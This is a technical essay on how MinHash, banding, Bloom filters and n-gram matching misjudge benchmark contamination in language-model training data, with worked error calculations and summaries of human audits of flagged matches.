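Signatures take up a lot of space, and Li and König (2009), in *b-Bit Minwise Hashing*, found a way to shrink them. They keep only the last few binary digits of each number, sometimes just one. Two different numbers then often look the same. If a program keeps t bits, the chance that two signatures match at a position rises from J to approximately

P(match) = J + (1 − J) / 2ᵗ

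The formula has two parts because the signatures can match in full, with probability J, or differ but still end in the same t bits by chance. It holds when each document contains only a tiny share of all possible n-grams, as real documents do.

For same-template documents with J = 0.70, one-bit signatures match at 0.70 + 0.15, or 85 percent, of positions. A program that treats this figure as the similarity and applies the threshold of 0.80 will flag 84.5 percent of these documents at k = 64 and 98.7 percent at k = 256. For unrelated documents of ordinary text with J = 0.05, the signatures match at 52.5 percent of positions, and about 1.6 in a million documents reach the threshold at k = 64. In a collection the size of C4, which has 360 million documents, that would be nearly 600 false positives for each benchmark item.

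Li and König avoid this by correcting for the lucky matches:

J estimate = (share of matches − 1/2ᵗ) / (1 − 1/2ᵗ)

With one bit per position, a match rate of 85 percent gives a corrected estimate of (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70, which is the true similarity. The correction removes the bias but magnifies the random error. To reach an estimate of 0.80, one-bit signatures have to match at 90 percent of positions, or at least 58 out of 64. Same-template pairs do so 13.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.0 percent when the signatures store full numbers.

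One-bit signatures need (1 + J)/J times as many positions to be as accurate as full ones. This factor is 2.4 at J = 0.70 and 3 at J = 0.5, and it grows without limit as J approaches zero. *Pb-Hash* (2023) mentions a factor of 11, which the formula gives for J = 0.1. Near a high threshold, one-bit signatures still take much less space. At J = 0.70, about 155 single bits are as accurate as 64 full numbers of 64 bits each, which take 4,096 bits.

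Li and König also tested the method on all 50 million pairs from a set of 10,000 news articles. Signatures with four bits per position had almost the same precision as those with full 32-bit numbers, and recall was mostly above 95 percent for every version. However, this test was fairly easy because few unrelated news articles have similarities close to the threshold. In a smaller experiment on finding words that tend to occur in the same documents, one-bit signatures had lower precision than full ones of the same length, especially when the threshold was low.

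### Band hashes and Bloom filters

A program that divides signatures into bands usually condenses the numbers in each band into one. Shenoy and colleagues hash each band to a 64-bit number, so that a program can find documents that share a band by looking for equal numbers. Two different bands can get the same number by accident, but the chance is only 1 in 2ʷ per comparison for w-bit numbers.

*LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2025) saves more space by storing the band values in Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a value, the program uses several hash functions to pick positions in the row and sets the bits there to 1. To look a value up, it checks whether all of that value's positions are 1. A value in the filter always passes, but a value that was never added can also pass if other values have set the same bits.

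LSHBloom has one filter for each band, and a match in any of them is enough to mark a document as a duplicate. If each of b filters wrongly reports a match with probability p, the chance of at least one wrong report is

1 − (1 − p)ᵇ

This combined error rate is close to bp when p is small, and Khan and colleagues can make it as low as they like by using longer filters. For 10 billion documents, signatures of 128 numbers and a threshold of 0.8, they calculate that nine filters with a combined error rate of 1 in 10 billion would take up 590 gigabytes, compared with 46 terabytes for a conventional index.

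LSHBloom adds a term b/N for accidental agreement between band values, where b is the number of bands and N is the number of possible values, and treats it as small even at 32 bits. It is small when a document is compared with one other document, at nine in 4.3 billion. But a filter holds the band values of every document added so far, and a new document can collide with any of them. At 32 bits, 10 billion random values would fill about 90 percent of the possible ones, so almost every new document would find a match in at least one of the nine filters. The optimised version of LSHBloom adds up 64-bit hashes and keeps 64 bits of the result, which lowers the chance of a new document colliding with any of the 10 billion to about 5 in a billion. This is very low, but still about 50 times the error rate the paper sets for the filters themselves.

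Bloom filters also keep no record of which document a band came from, so when a band matches, a developer can't compare the two texts to see whether the match is a real leak or template text.

### Matches on text the documents really share

Wider hashes and larger filters can make accidental matches as rare as a developer likes, but they don't affect matches from template text, because those n-grams do appear in both documents.

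The wireless benchmark makes it possible to isolate these matches. The training set that Li and colleagues searched ends in March 2023, and many of the benchmark's problems come from papers dated April 2023 or later. The training set can't contain those papers, so any match must come from other text. Of the test problems from these later papers, the search flagged 64.5 percent with 8-grams, 23.6 percent with 10-grams and 3.1 percent with 13-grams.

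Hash collisions can't explain this rate, although Li and colleagues call it a proxy for them. At 64 bits, the expected number of accidental hits across the whole benchmark was 0.0002, so the flagged problems must share real runs of words or symbols with older papers. Some of these runs may be stock phrases and standard definitions. Others may come from closely related work, which is why Li and colleagues warn that the rate is not a general estimate of false positives.

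## Why a threshold may fail to separate leaks from shared wording

A threshold can separate leaks from shared wording only if the leaks score higher. When documents share template text, an unleaked pair can have a higher true similarity than a leaked one, and then no signature length or threshold will separate the two.

### How banding acts as a threshold

With banding, only pairs that agree on at least one whole band become candidates for comparison, so the number of bands (b) and the length of each band (r) determine which pairs qualify.

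Shenoy and colleagues derive the chance step by step. Two signatures agree at any one position with probability J, and at all r positions of a band with probability Jʳ. They therefore differ somewhere in that band with probability 1 − Jʳ, and somewhere in every band with probability (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ. In all other cases, at least one band matches in full:

P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

More bands raise this chance, and longer bands lower it. Published settings vary widely. *Zyda* (Tokpanov, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of a general training set, one with nine bands of 13 for a threshold of 0.80 and one with 32 bands of 4 for a threshold of 0.40. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) uses 14 bands of 8 on a large web collection. Shenoy and colleagues chose 50 bands of 2 for clinical notes to miss as little as possible.

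| Setting | J = 0.5 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.8 | J = 0.9 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 bands of 13 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 14 bands of 8 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.92 | over 0.999 | 0.72 |
| 32 bands of 4 | 0.87 | over 0.999 | about 1 | about 1 | 0.42 |
| 50 bands of 2 | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | 0.14 |

The last column gives (1/b)^(1/r), the similarity that *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a report on a Somali web collection, uses as the middle of the curve. A pair with that similarity becomes a candidate about 64 percent of the time.

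The same stated threshold can stand for quite different checks. The setting with nine bands has a nominal threshold of 0.80, but it finds only 40 percent of pairs whose similarity is exactly 0.80 and lets through 8 percent of pairs at 0.70. If a million leases have a similarity of 0.70 to a benchmark item, about 84,000 of them become candidates. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) also uses a nominal threshold of 0.8, on a collection of mathematical web pages, but with 20 bands of 13. By the formula, this finds 68 percent of pairs at 0.80 and lets through 18 percent at 0.70.

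A much longer signature makes the curve steeper. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes signatures of 9,000 numbers, split into 450 bands of 20, which find 99.4 percent of pairs with a similarity of 0.80. The formula still gives pairs with a similarity of 0.70 a 30 percent chance of being found.

Developers' published error rates for such settings can be misleading. For nine bands of 13, Tokpanov and colleagues derive a false-negative rate of 3.3 percent and a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent. These figures are the areas between the curve and a perfect step at 0.80, a calculation that treats every similarity from 0 to 1 as equally common. The range from 0.80 to 1 is a fifth of the scale, so a false-negative area of 3.3 percent means the check misses about 17 percent of pairs in that range on average. In a domain full of templates, similarities may cluster just below the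 threshold, where false positives are most likely.

A program can also require more than one matching band. *UltraData-Code* (2026) uses 17 bands of 15 hash values on a training set of source code, and requires one matching band for Go files, two for Java and three for Python. Going from one band to three cuts the chance of a match at J = 0.70 from 8 percent to 0.007 percent, but it also cuts the chance at J = 0.90 from 98 percent to 71 percent.

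Many programs then chain the matches. If A matches B and B matches C, the program puts all three in one group without comparing A with C. Shenoy and colleagues point out that J(A, C) can be as low as J(A, B) + J(B, C) − 1, so a chain of two links of 0.80 guarantees a similarity of only 0.60 between its first and last documents, and a chain of five guarantees no similarity at all. A developer who removes the whole group around a benchmark item could discard documents that share no wording with it.

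### Innocent pairs that score higher than leaks

Suppose two unrelated documents share T n-grams from a template and each has U n-grams of its own. Together they contain T + 2U distinct n-grams, so

J = T / (T + 2U)

With T = 900 and U = 100, the pair without a leak scores 900/1,100, or about 0.82, so an exact comparison with a threshold of 0.80 would flag it.

Now suppose that one of these documents is a benchmark item, and that someone moves its content into a different template of 900 n-grams. A teacher might copy a case history from one hospital's form into another's, for example. If all 100 distinctive n-grams survive, the leak shares those 100 with the item, while each document has 900 that the other lacks:

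J = 100 / (100 + 900 + 900) = 0.05

The uncontaminated document scores 0.82 and the leak scores 0.05, so a threshold low enough to flag the leak would also flag every document written on the original template. Banding doesn't help either, because nine bands of 13 rows would make the uncontaminated pair a candidate about half the time and the leak practically never. Even 50 bands of two rows would find only 13 percent of such leaks.

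When the two templates are equally long, the order reverses once T exceeds U, that is, when the template makes up more than half of each document. An innocent pair reaches a threshold of 0.80 only when T is at least eight times U, which makes the template at least 89 percent of the document. This is plausible for a standard form but not for most merger agreements or free-text clinical notes.

The reversal also depends on the leak losing its template. An exact copy scores 1, and a copy that keeps the template but has half of its distinctive n-grams rewritten still scores 0.90. A threshold of 0.85 would separate both from the innocent document.

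*Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages* (Henzinger, 2006) describes real templates of this kind among 1.6 billion web pages. Pages from a database of genetic sequences had 200 to 400 tokens and differed in 10 to 30 consecutive tokens. Pages from a database on the history of Herefordshire had 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and differed in about 20. The program used 8-grams and six bands of 14, and matched two pages if they agreed on at least two bands.

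A run of 20 changed tokens alters 27 of a page's 8-grams, because the seven that begin just before the run also overlap it. Two Herefordshire pages of 1,500 tokens that differ only by such a run would have a similarity of 0.96, and the program would match them 96 percent of the time. Two genetic pages of 300 tokens would have a similarity of 0.83 and only a 7 percent chance of a match. Yet pairs from the genetic database made up 19 percent of a sample of 96,556 matches, and pairs from the Herefordshire database another 9 percent. A person examined some of these matches and judged all the examined ones to be false.

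### Short items inside long documents

Jaccard similarity also misses exact copies inside long documents. If a document of 5,000 n-grams contains all of a 100-n-gram item, J is 0.02, although containment is 1. A Jaccard threshold of 0.80 can find an exact copy only if the item makes up at least 80 percent of the document.

MinHash signatures can't easily be used to measure containment instead. Broder proved that a fixed-size sample is enough to estimate Jaccard similarity, but the sample for containment has to grow with the document. One of Broder's workarounds keeps a smaller fraction of the hash values from longer documents. For a document of 5,000 n-grams, it keeps about one in 32, which leaves about three from the 100-n-gram item. Broder concedes that estimates for very short texts inside much longer ones are "rather error prone".

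Another approach converts the containment threshold into a Jaccard threshold. *GB-KMV* (2018), on approximate containment search, explains how this works in an earlier method called *LSH Ensemble* (2016). Let the item have q n-grams and the document x. If containment is t, they share tq n-grams and have x + q − tq distinct ones between them, so

J = t / (x/q + 1 − t)

The Jaccard threshold depends on the document's length, so the program sorts documents into groups of similar length and searches each group separately. To avoid missing matches, it has to use the threshold for the longest document in the group. For an item with 100 n-grams, a containment threshold of 0.8, and a group of documents with 1,000 to 5,000 n-grams, the Jaccard threshold is 0.016. But a document with 1,000 n-grams reaches that threshold with a containment of only 0.17. Narrower groups reduce these false positives but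 require more searches.

Contamination checks can avoid the problem because benchmarks are small enough to measure containment exactly by n-gram lookup. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check that removes a training document if it contains at least 30 percent of any item's distinct 13-grams. That percentage does not depend on the document's length.

The score in *Infini-gram mini* counts every piece of an item that occurs anywhere in the training data, even if the pieces come from different documents. If a contract question consists mostly of standard clauses, unrelated contracts could each contain a piece of it, and the question could count as dirty even though no single document contains the whole question.

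### How the length of the n-grams moves both errors

An n-gram matches only if all its words are the same, so changing one word in a leaked passage can remove up to n matches. Longer n-grams therefore miss more edited leaks, while shorter ones match more text that shares wording but wasn't leaked.

Suppose a 100-word benchmark item quotes the 23-word first sentence of Federal Rule 10(b). A study site copies the item but replaces every tenth word, leaving ten unbroken runs of nine words. Another page quotes the same sentence but shares nothing else with the item. The table shows how many of the item's n-grams occur on each page, assuming that none repeats.

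| n | N-grams in the item | On the page with the edited leak | On the innocent page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98 | 70 (71%) | 21 (21%) |
| 5 | 96 | 50 (52%) | 19 (20%) |
| 8 | 93 | 20 (22%) | 16 (17%) |
| 13 | 88 | 0 | 11 (12.5%) |

With 13-grams, the innocent page that quotes Rule 10(b) scores higher than the edited leak, so again no threshold works. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), which studies computer-written textbooks used as training data, flags any document that shares even one 13-gram with a test item. That rule would remove the innocent page and keep the leak. The paper calls its counts upper bounds on leakage because partial overlaps are enough for a flag. But the check covers only verbatim overlap, as the paper acknowledges, so the counts are upper bounds only for verbatim leaks.

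In the table, 3-grams look like the best choice only because the innocent page shares nothing with the item except the rule. In practice, a long legal textbook will contain phrases such as "one of the" and "the court held", and could easily include many of an item's 3-grams by chance. *K2-Horizon* describes changing a tool's default from 5-grams to 8-grams for questions so that a match required a longer overlap.

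Templates with a single block of new text respond in the same way, though less strongly. If two pages of L tokens differ only in a run of x tokens in the middle, and no n-gram repeats,

J = (L − x − 2(n − 1)) / (L + x)

For the genetic pages with L = 300 and x = 20, J is 0.83 with 8-grams and 0.85 with 5-grams. That small rise increases the chance of a match in Henzinger's program from 7 to 12 percent. Henzinger suggests trying 5-grams but warns that they would make errors more likely on these databases.

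Very short items cause a separate difficulty because an item with fewer than n words has no n-grams, so some programs compare the whole text instead. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026), on a benchmark for finding code in a business-software language, reports 46 exact matches between benchmark questions and training questions. All are generic titles of at most 12 words, such as "Copy an array". A minimum length would exclude such matches. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), on a model for proving theorems, automatically confirms a match between formal statements only if they have at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. This rule could fail to confirm a leaked short statement unless the training text copies it byte for byte or its origin is on record.

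### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a check that rarely flags an innocent document can produce mostly false flags, because leaks are so rare. Precision depends on three quantities: the share of training documents that contain a leak (π), recall (R), and the false-positive rate (F), which is the share of innocent documents that the check flags. Real leaks that the check flags make up πR of all documents, and innocent documents that it flags make up (1 − π)F, so

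precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a check finds 90 percent of leaks and flags only 0.1 percent of documents without leaks. If one document in 100,000 contains a leak, a million documents contain ten, and the check finds nine of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,990, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

Reports on real training sets suggest that leaks can be even rarer. The check in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* removed 20,671 samples, or about 0.09 percent of the data for the later stages of training. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) found 17 verified leaks in 159.6 million computer-written science texts. The table shows the results of the same hypothetical check at all three rates.

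| Documents with a leak | Correct flags per million documents | False flags per million documents | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (*Nemotron 3.5*) | 810 | 999 | 45% |
| 1 in 100,000 (invented) | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 17 in 159.6 million (*QVAC Genesis III*) | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.01% |

The true rates may be higher, since the developers could count only the leaks they found. But leaks would have to be far more common to change the conclusion for the last two rows.

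The actual check in *QVAC Genesis III* made far fewer errors than the invented one. People inspected 190 initial matches with SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and all were false. That is about one false positive per 840,000 documents, yet these false matches alone outnumbered the verified leaks eleven to one.

A low overall false-positive rate can also hide a high rate in one domain. Suppose 1 percent of a collection consists of leases with a similarity of 0.70 to a benchmark item, and the rest is ordinary text. A check with nine bands of 13 would flag 8 percent of the leases and almost nothing else, so its overall false-positive rate would be about 0.08 percent. A developer might accept that rate, although nearly every flagged document would be a lease with no leaked text.

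Developers also need to know whether a false-positive rate refers to documents or to pairs. A check that wrongly matches one pair in a million will flag about 1 percent of uncontaminated documents if it compares each document with 10,000 benchmark items and the errors are independent.

### What the remedies give up

The table below compares the earlier item, which has 900 template n-grams and 100 of its own, with three documents: one that uses the same template but doesn't leak the item, one that leaks the item in a new template, and one that contains an exact copy but is 50 times as long.

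| Measure | Innocent document | Leak in a new template | Exact copy in a long document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Containment of the item | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Weighted containment, template in 1% of documents | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Weighted containment, template in 50% of documents | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Containment after subtracting the template | 0 | 1 | 1 |

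Containment solves the length problem but not the template problem. It even raises the innocent document's score from 0.82 to 0.90. Unlike Jaccard similarity, it also doesn't lower the scores of very long documents, which can contain many of an item's n-grams by chance.

Giving rare n-grams more weight is meant to solve the template problem. An n-gram that appears in half of all documents says little about where a text came from, while one that appears in a single document is strong evidence of copying. The usual weight is the inverse document frequency (IDF), which in its simplest form is

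idf = ln(N / d)

where N is the number of documents and d is the number that contain the n-gram. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open model of that name, gives the score as the total weight of the n-grams that the item shares with the training text, divided by the total weight of all the item's n-grams. *K2-Horizon* and *IronLLM* (2026), on small models for robots, also describe checks that give more weight to rare n-grams.

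How well this works depends on how common the template is. In a collection of a million documents, an n-gram that occurs in only one document has a weight of 13.8, and one that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.69. If the item's 100 distinctive n-grams are of the first kind and its 900 template n-grams are of the second, the distinctive ones weigh 1,382 in total and the template ones 624, so the leak scores higher than the innocent document.

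If only 1 percent of the documents use the template, each of its n-grams weighs 4.6. They total 4,145, three times the total for the distinctive n-grams, so the innocent document again scores higher. With these numbers, the weighting restores the right order only if more than about 22 percent of documents use the template. Hardly any lease or hospital form is that common in a general web collection, so a developer would have to count frequencies among leases only, or among notes from the same hospital.

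Weighting n-grams by rarity also misses some real leaks. A short programming exercise whose solution is a common idiom has few rare n-grams, so even an exact copy scores low. If the frequencies come from the training data, a leak copied across many websites also scores lower because its wording looks common. A page that contains no leak can still score high if it quotes an obscure statute, because few other documents contain that wording.

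Subtracting template text goes further by ignoring the shared n-grams altogether. *MixtureVitae* (2025), on an openly licensed training set, describes a program that does this in two ways. It filters out common boilerplate and exam instructions with a list of patterns. It also drops every 13-gram in a benchmark's test questions that occurs in the benchmark's own training questions, since wording common to both sets is probably part of the format. In the table, perfect subtraction gives the innocent document a score of 0 and both leaks a score of 1.

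Removing template text perfectly would require knowing exactly which words belong to the template. Patterns written for exam instructions won't match a hospital's headings, and some benchmarks have no training questions to subtract. Sometimes the answer is itself template text. If a CUAD question asks for a standard clause, for example, subtraction could remove the text that would reveal the leak.

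Blanks in a form cause problems for both weighting and subtraction. Filling a one-word blank, such as a name, produces up to 13 distinct 13-grams, each with one new word and 12 words of template. These n-grams are rare, so they get a high weight and subtraction doesn't remove them. But moving the name to a different form eliminates all of them. Eight such blanks could produce about 100 distinctive n-grams, and a leak in a new template would share none of them. The table's scores for that leak assume that its distinctive n-grams come from continuous passages.

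Computing the exact similarity of each candidate pair removes only the false positives that come from signatures and banding. *SomaliWeb v1* keeps a pair only if its true similarity is at least 0.80. This rule would discard all 84,000 candidate lease pairs with a similarity of 0.70, but it would keep the innocent pair at 0.82. It also can't recover leaks that never became candidates.

Many short bands miss fewer leaks at the start but leave more texts to compare. Shenoy and colleagues used 50 bands of 2 on their 10 million clinical notes, which produced about 341 million pairs. Developers sometimes save time by skipping or weakening the comparison. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) verifies candidates using only the similarity estimated from the signatures, so sampling error remains.

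The developers of Beam skipped the full edit-distance comparison for some highly repetitive groups and very long documents when they removed near-duplicates from their training data. The developers of Olmo 3 compared every pair only in groups of fewer than 500 documents, and used a second, stricter round of banding for larger groups. But the largest groups often have the most template text. Tokpanov and colleagues found that their largest groups usually contained short low-quality documents or widely distributed texts such as licence agreements and advertisements. These methods may therefore skip the exact comparison for the pairs that most need it.

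A second check can greatly improve precision if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. In the invented example with ten leaks per million documents, the first check produced nine correct flags and 1,000 false ones. Suppose a second check keeps 90 percent of the leaks and 1 percent of the other documents. About eight correct flags and ten false ones remain, so precision rises from 0.9 percent to 45 percent, while recall falls from 90 percent to 81 percent.

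Two measures of shared wording are unlikely to be independent, because the same template raises both scores. A second check needs other evidence, such as whether the answer appears near the question. The tools in *Olmo 3* and *K2-Horizon* score questions, answers and source passages separately for this reason, so a contract that appears in the training data without the benchmark's question counts as weaker evidence of a leak than a copy of the whole item. This misses some leaks, since a site may publish a question without its answer. *daVinci-Prover* leaves approximate matches to human reviewers, who can judge whether two texts pose the same problem but can read only a small share of the flagged matches.

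## What people found when they checked flagged matches

In three studies, people read flagged matches one by one and recorded how many were real. In Henzinger's study of 1.6 billion web pages, the source of the genetic and Herefordshire database examples, a person compared pairs of matching pages. Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, examined matches between 83 programming benchmarks and the training data of StarCoder, an open code model. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, examined matches between Portuguese benchmarks, including Brazil's bar exam, and the data they used to fine-tune a small language model.

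| Audit | What people read | Real matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henzinger | 1,910 pairs of web pages | About 730 | 38% |
| Zhou and colleagues | About 6,700 pairs of a benchmark item and a code file | About 1,950 | 29% |
| Menezes and colleagues | 73 benchmark items | 19 to 42, depending on what counts as a leak | 26% to 58% |

Each of these averages combines groups of matches with very different error rates.

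### Web pages that share a template

Henzinger's signature program returned 1.8 billion pairs of pages, and a person judged a random sample of 1,910. A pair counted as correct if the texts differed only in incidental details, such as a timestamp, a visitor count or a web address, or in ways a visitor couldn't see. It counted as incorrect if the main content differed, as with an online shop's pages for two different products that share the same surrounding text. Someone checking for contamination has to make much the same judgment about two leases that share a form.

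| Pairs | Number judged | Correct | Incorrect | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,910 | 38% | 53% | 9% |
| Both pages on one site | 1,758 | 34% | 57% | 9% |
| Pages on different sites | 152 | 86% | 6% | 8% |

Henzinger attributes the low precision within sites to template text, since pages on one site often differ only in the item at the centre. Precision for different sites was 86 percent mostly because 108 of the 152 pairs were easy cases, in which the pages differed only in their web address. The most common were advertisements for unused domain names. Two hospitals or law firms that use the same form would also count as different sites, so a developer can't expect 86 percent precision for clinical notes or contracts just because they come from different places.

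Requiring agreement on more bands raised precision but lost most of the correct pairs. Of the pairs that agreed on exactly two of the six bands, 24 percent were correct, compared with 85 percent of those that agreed on all six. But only 106 pairs in the sample agreed on all six, so requiring this would have kept about one in eight of the correct pairs.

The two databases, with 28 percent of the sampled pairs and no correct ones among those examined, had an enormous effect on the average. Since 53 percent of all pairs were incorrect, the databases probably account for about half of the errors, and without them precision would have been about 53 percent. (Henzinger's conclusion gives 28 percent as their share of the incorrect pairs, but the detailed results give it as their share of all sampled pairs, and a second sample of 170,318 pairs confirmed it.)

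Two databases can have this much influence because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pages. A database that fills in one template for 10,000 records can produce up to 50 million matching pairs. If training data contained 10,000 notes on one hospital's template, precision measured over pairs could likewise reflect that template more than anything else.

Henzinger also tested an algorithm devised by Moses Charikar. It assigns each token a fixed random list of 384 entries, each +1 or −1. To represent a page, the program adds up the lists of all its tokens and records whether each of the 384 sums is positive, which gives 384 bits. Pages with mostly the same tokens agree on most of the bits, even if the tokens are in a different order. The program flagged pairs of pages that agreed on at least 372 bits.

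This algorithm had a precision of 50 percent, with 27 percent of pairs incorrect and 23 percent undecided. Most of the undecided pairs were forms with different values already filled in. It returned only three of the sampled pairs from the two databases, because every token affects the bits and a run of 10 to 30 changed tokens was enough to bring the number of matching bits below 372.

However, the algorithm had trouble with another template, a British business directory whose pages of about 1,000 tokens differed in only one to five tokens, such as a phone number. Pairs from this directory made up 9 percent of the algorithm's matches, and all those the judge examined were incorrect. The signature program returned none of these pairs in the sample. Henzinger's explanation is that the changes were scattered, so they altered more 8-grams than a single run of the same length would have.

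Henzinger combined the two algorithms because they made different mistakes. The combined program kept a signature match only if the pages also agreed on at least 355 of the 384 bits. Henzinger chose this threshold using half the judged pairs and tested it on the other half. Precision rose to 79 percent, and the program kept 79 percent of the correct pairs the signatures had found. I estimate from the published percentages that it discarded about nine in ten of the incorrect pairs.

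Requiring a third matching band would have given lower precision (56 percent) and kept fewer of the correct pairs (about 67 percent). Two measures of shared wording can therefore correct some of each other's errors if they respond to different kinds of change. However, 19 percent of the same-site pairs that passed both tests were still incorrect. Two copies of a form that differ only in one or two short blanks could easily pass both, because filling in the blanks changes few 8-grams and few bits.

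Only one person judged the pairs in the audit, so we can't tell how often a second judge would have disagreed. That person also couldn't evaluate some pages, mostly ones in Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

### How a few benchmarks can decide the average

Zhou and colleagues had much better evidence that their labels were reliable. They compared about 109,000 benchmark items with 46 million Python, Java and C/C++ files, a total of 1.7 trillion comparisons. They used signatures and banding to find candidate pairs, then flagged those with a Jaccard similarity above 0.7, measured on 2-grams. Eight annotators, each with at least four years of programming experience, labelled the flagged pairs. Two judged each pair independently, and a third settled any disagreement.

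A pair counted as real if the texts were the same apart from formatting and comments, or if the code did the same thing with different names or syntax. Pairs that addressed similar tasks for different purposes did not count. The annotators' Cohen's kappa for these judgments, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.96 out of 1.

Zhou and colleagues give the number of flagged pairs as 6,643 in one place and 6,691 in another, while the counts for individual benchmarks add up to 6,667. They report 1,950 real pairs, but the individual counts add up to 1,926. Overall precision is about 29 percent whichever figures one uses, and it varies far more between benchmarks than between these totals.

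| Benchmark | Flagged pairs | Real pairs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | 84 | 84 | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 59 | 53 | 90% |
| APPS | 240 | 193 | 80% |
| BigCloneBench | 667 | 513 | 77% |
| BugsInPy | 322 | 56 | 17% |
| SWE-bench | 2,175 | 221 | 10% |
| ConDefects | 205 | 8 | 4% |
| CodeReview (Java) | 1,330 | 0 | 0% |
| All 83 | 6,667 | 1,926 | 29% |

QuixBugs consists of 40 short programs, each with a bug in one line, and StarCoder's training data included a copy of the whole benchmark. All seven matches with HumanEval and MBPP were also real, although StarCoder's developers had already tried to remove those benchmarks from the training data. SWE-bench and the Java parts of two related benchmarks, CodeReview and CodeReviewNew, accounted for 3,741 of the 4,741 false pairs. For the other 80 benchmarks, precision was 63 percent.

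The benchmarks that caused trouble would have been hard to predict. The same check flagged 1,330 pairs in the Java part of CodeReview and none in the Python or C/C++ parts. Its precision was 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people have validated, but 10 percent on the full benchmark. Someone who had measured only the subset could reasonably have expected about the same precision on the full benchmark.

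If the 500 tasks produced the same matches in both comparisons, the remaining 2,000 or so tasks produced all but six of SWE-bench's 1,954 false pairs. A few of those tasks may have matched a large number of files. Matching on 2-grams may also have contributed to the false pairs, because unrelated programs in the same language share many two-token sequences.

The results look much better if we count benchmark items instead of pairs. Zhou and colleagues report that the program flagged 2 percent of the items at least once, which would be about 2,200, and they confirmed leaks for 1,530, or about 70 percent of those flagged. Because the 2 percent is rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. Dropping every flagged item from the benchmarks would have been the right decision more often than not, but deleting the training file in every flagged pair would probably have removed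 mostly files that contained no leaked items.

Real leaks were also concentrated in a few repositories, with three accounting for 830 of the confirmed pairs, or about 43 percent. A copy of the search engine Elasticsearch accounted for 509 of these, nearly all matches with BigCloneBench, a benchmark for recognising copied Java code. Without that repository, the check's overall precision would have been 23 percent instead of 29 percent.

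Zhou and colleagues report an average leak rate of 4.8 percent for the Python benchmarks, but this gives QuixBugs, which has 40 items, the same weight as benchmarks with thousands. QuixBugs alone accounts for 2.8 of the 4.8 percentage points. About 1.3 percent of all the Python items leaked.

One of the individual rates also appears to be wrong. For APPS, a collection of problems from programming websites, Zhou and colleagues list 108 leaked items out of 10,000, which is 1.1 percent, but report a rate of 10.8 percent. Correcting this rate would lower the Python average to about 4.5 percent. They also used leaked APPS problems to compare model scores, and used their labelled items to test whether leaks can be detected from a model's predictions.

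### Which matches count as leaks

In the first two audits, people decided whether two texts were duplicates. Menezes and colleagues instead asked why each match had occurred, and their audit shows how much precision depends on the definition of a leak. They compared 15,026 items from 11 benchmarks with the 294,223 examples in their fine-tuning data, the instructions and answers they had trained the model on after its general training. They flagged every item that shared at least one 13-gram with that data, and read all 73 flagged items, about 0.5 percent of the total.

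| Reason for the match | Items |
|---|---|
| Legal template text, such as the name of a statute or the preamble of a law | 26 |
| Past exam questions republished on exam-preparation websites | 23 |
| Well-known literature or other culture that both texts quote | 5 |
| Sentences or paragraphs shared with another dataset | 19 |

The 26 legal matches are false positives, like the pages that quote Federal Rule 10(b). They make up over a third of the total, even though the search required 13 identical words in a row. The five cultural matches are also false positives, unless answering the question requires completing or identifying the quotation.

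Republished exam questions should count as leaks, although it is unclear how much they help the model. Menezes and colleagues point out that most of the computer-written instructions in the training data ask for a summary or an explanation rather than the correct option. But an explanation of an exam question can contain the reasoning that leads to the answer. In the clearest case they found, a training instruction repeated the invented facts of a bar exam question almost word for word, including the fictitious names. Invented names are good evidence of a leak because, unlike the name of a statute, they are unlikely to appear in an unrelated legal text.

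The 19 matches with other datasets are harder to classify. Menezes and colleagues call them real overlap, but 16 of them come from a single paragraph, which appears in 16 items of the benchmark FaQuAD-NLI and in a dataset in the training data. Other items share sentences with a training dataset that labels them differently. A model trained on these texts has seen part of the benchmark's material, but not necessarily the question or the answer.

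Precision is 26 percent (19 of 73) if only the dataset overlaps count as leaks, 32 percent if only the republished exams count, and 58 percent if both do. I would count the exams and treat the dataset overlaps as weaker evidence. Menezes and colleagues don't report how many people read the matches or how often they agreed. They also checked only the fine-tuning data, so the audit doesn't cover leaks in the much larger collection the model first trained on.

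The same choice changes the results for general benchmarks. *Infini-gram mini* used the language model GPT-4o-mini to sort the items from 24 benchmarks that the program had marked as dirty (at least 80 percent matched).

| Category | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Web crawl from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with the answer in the benchmark's format | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| Question with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
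| Question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| False positive | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

About 94 percent of the items flagged in the 2025 crawl were leaks if finding the question online counts as a leak, but only 64 percent were if the answer must appear with it. The 64 percent figure may be too low, because GPT-4o-mini checked only about 850 characters around one match for each item and would have missed an answer key further down the page.

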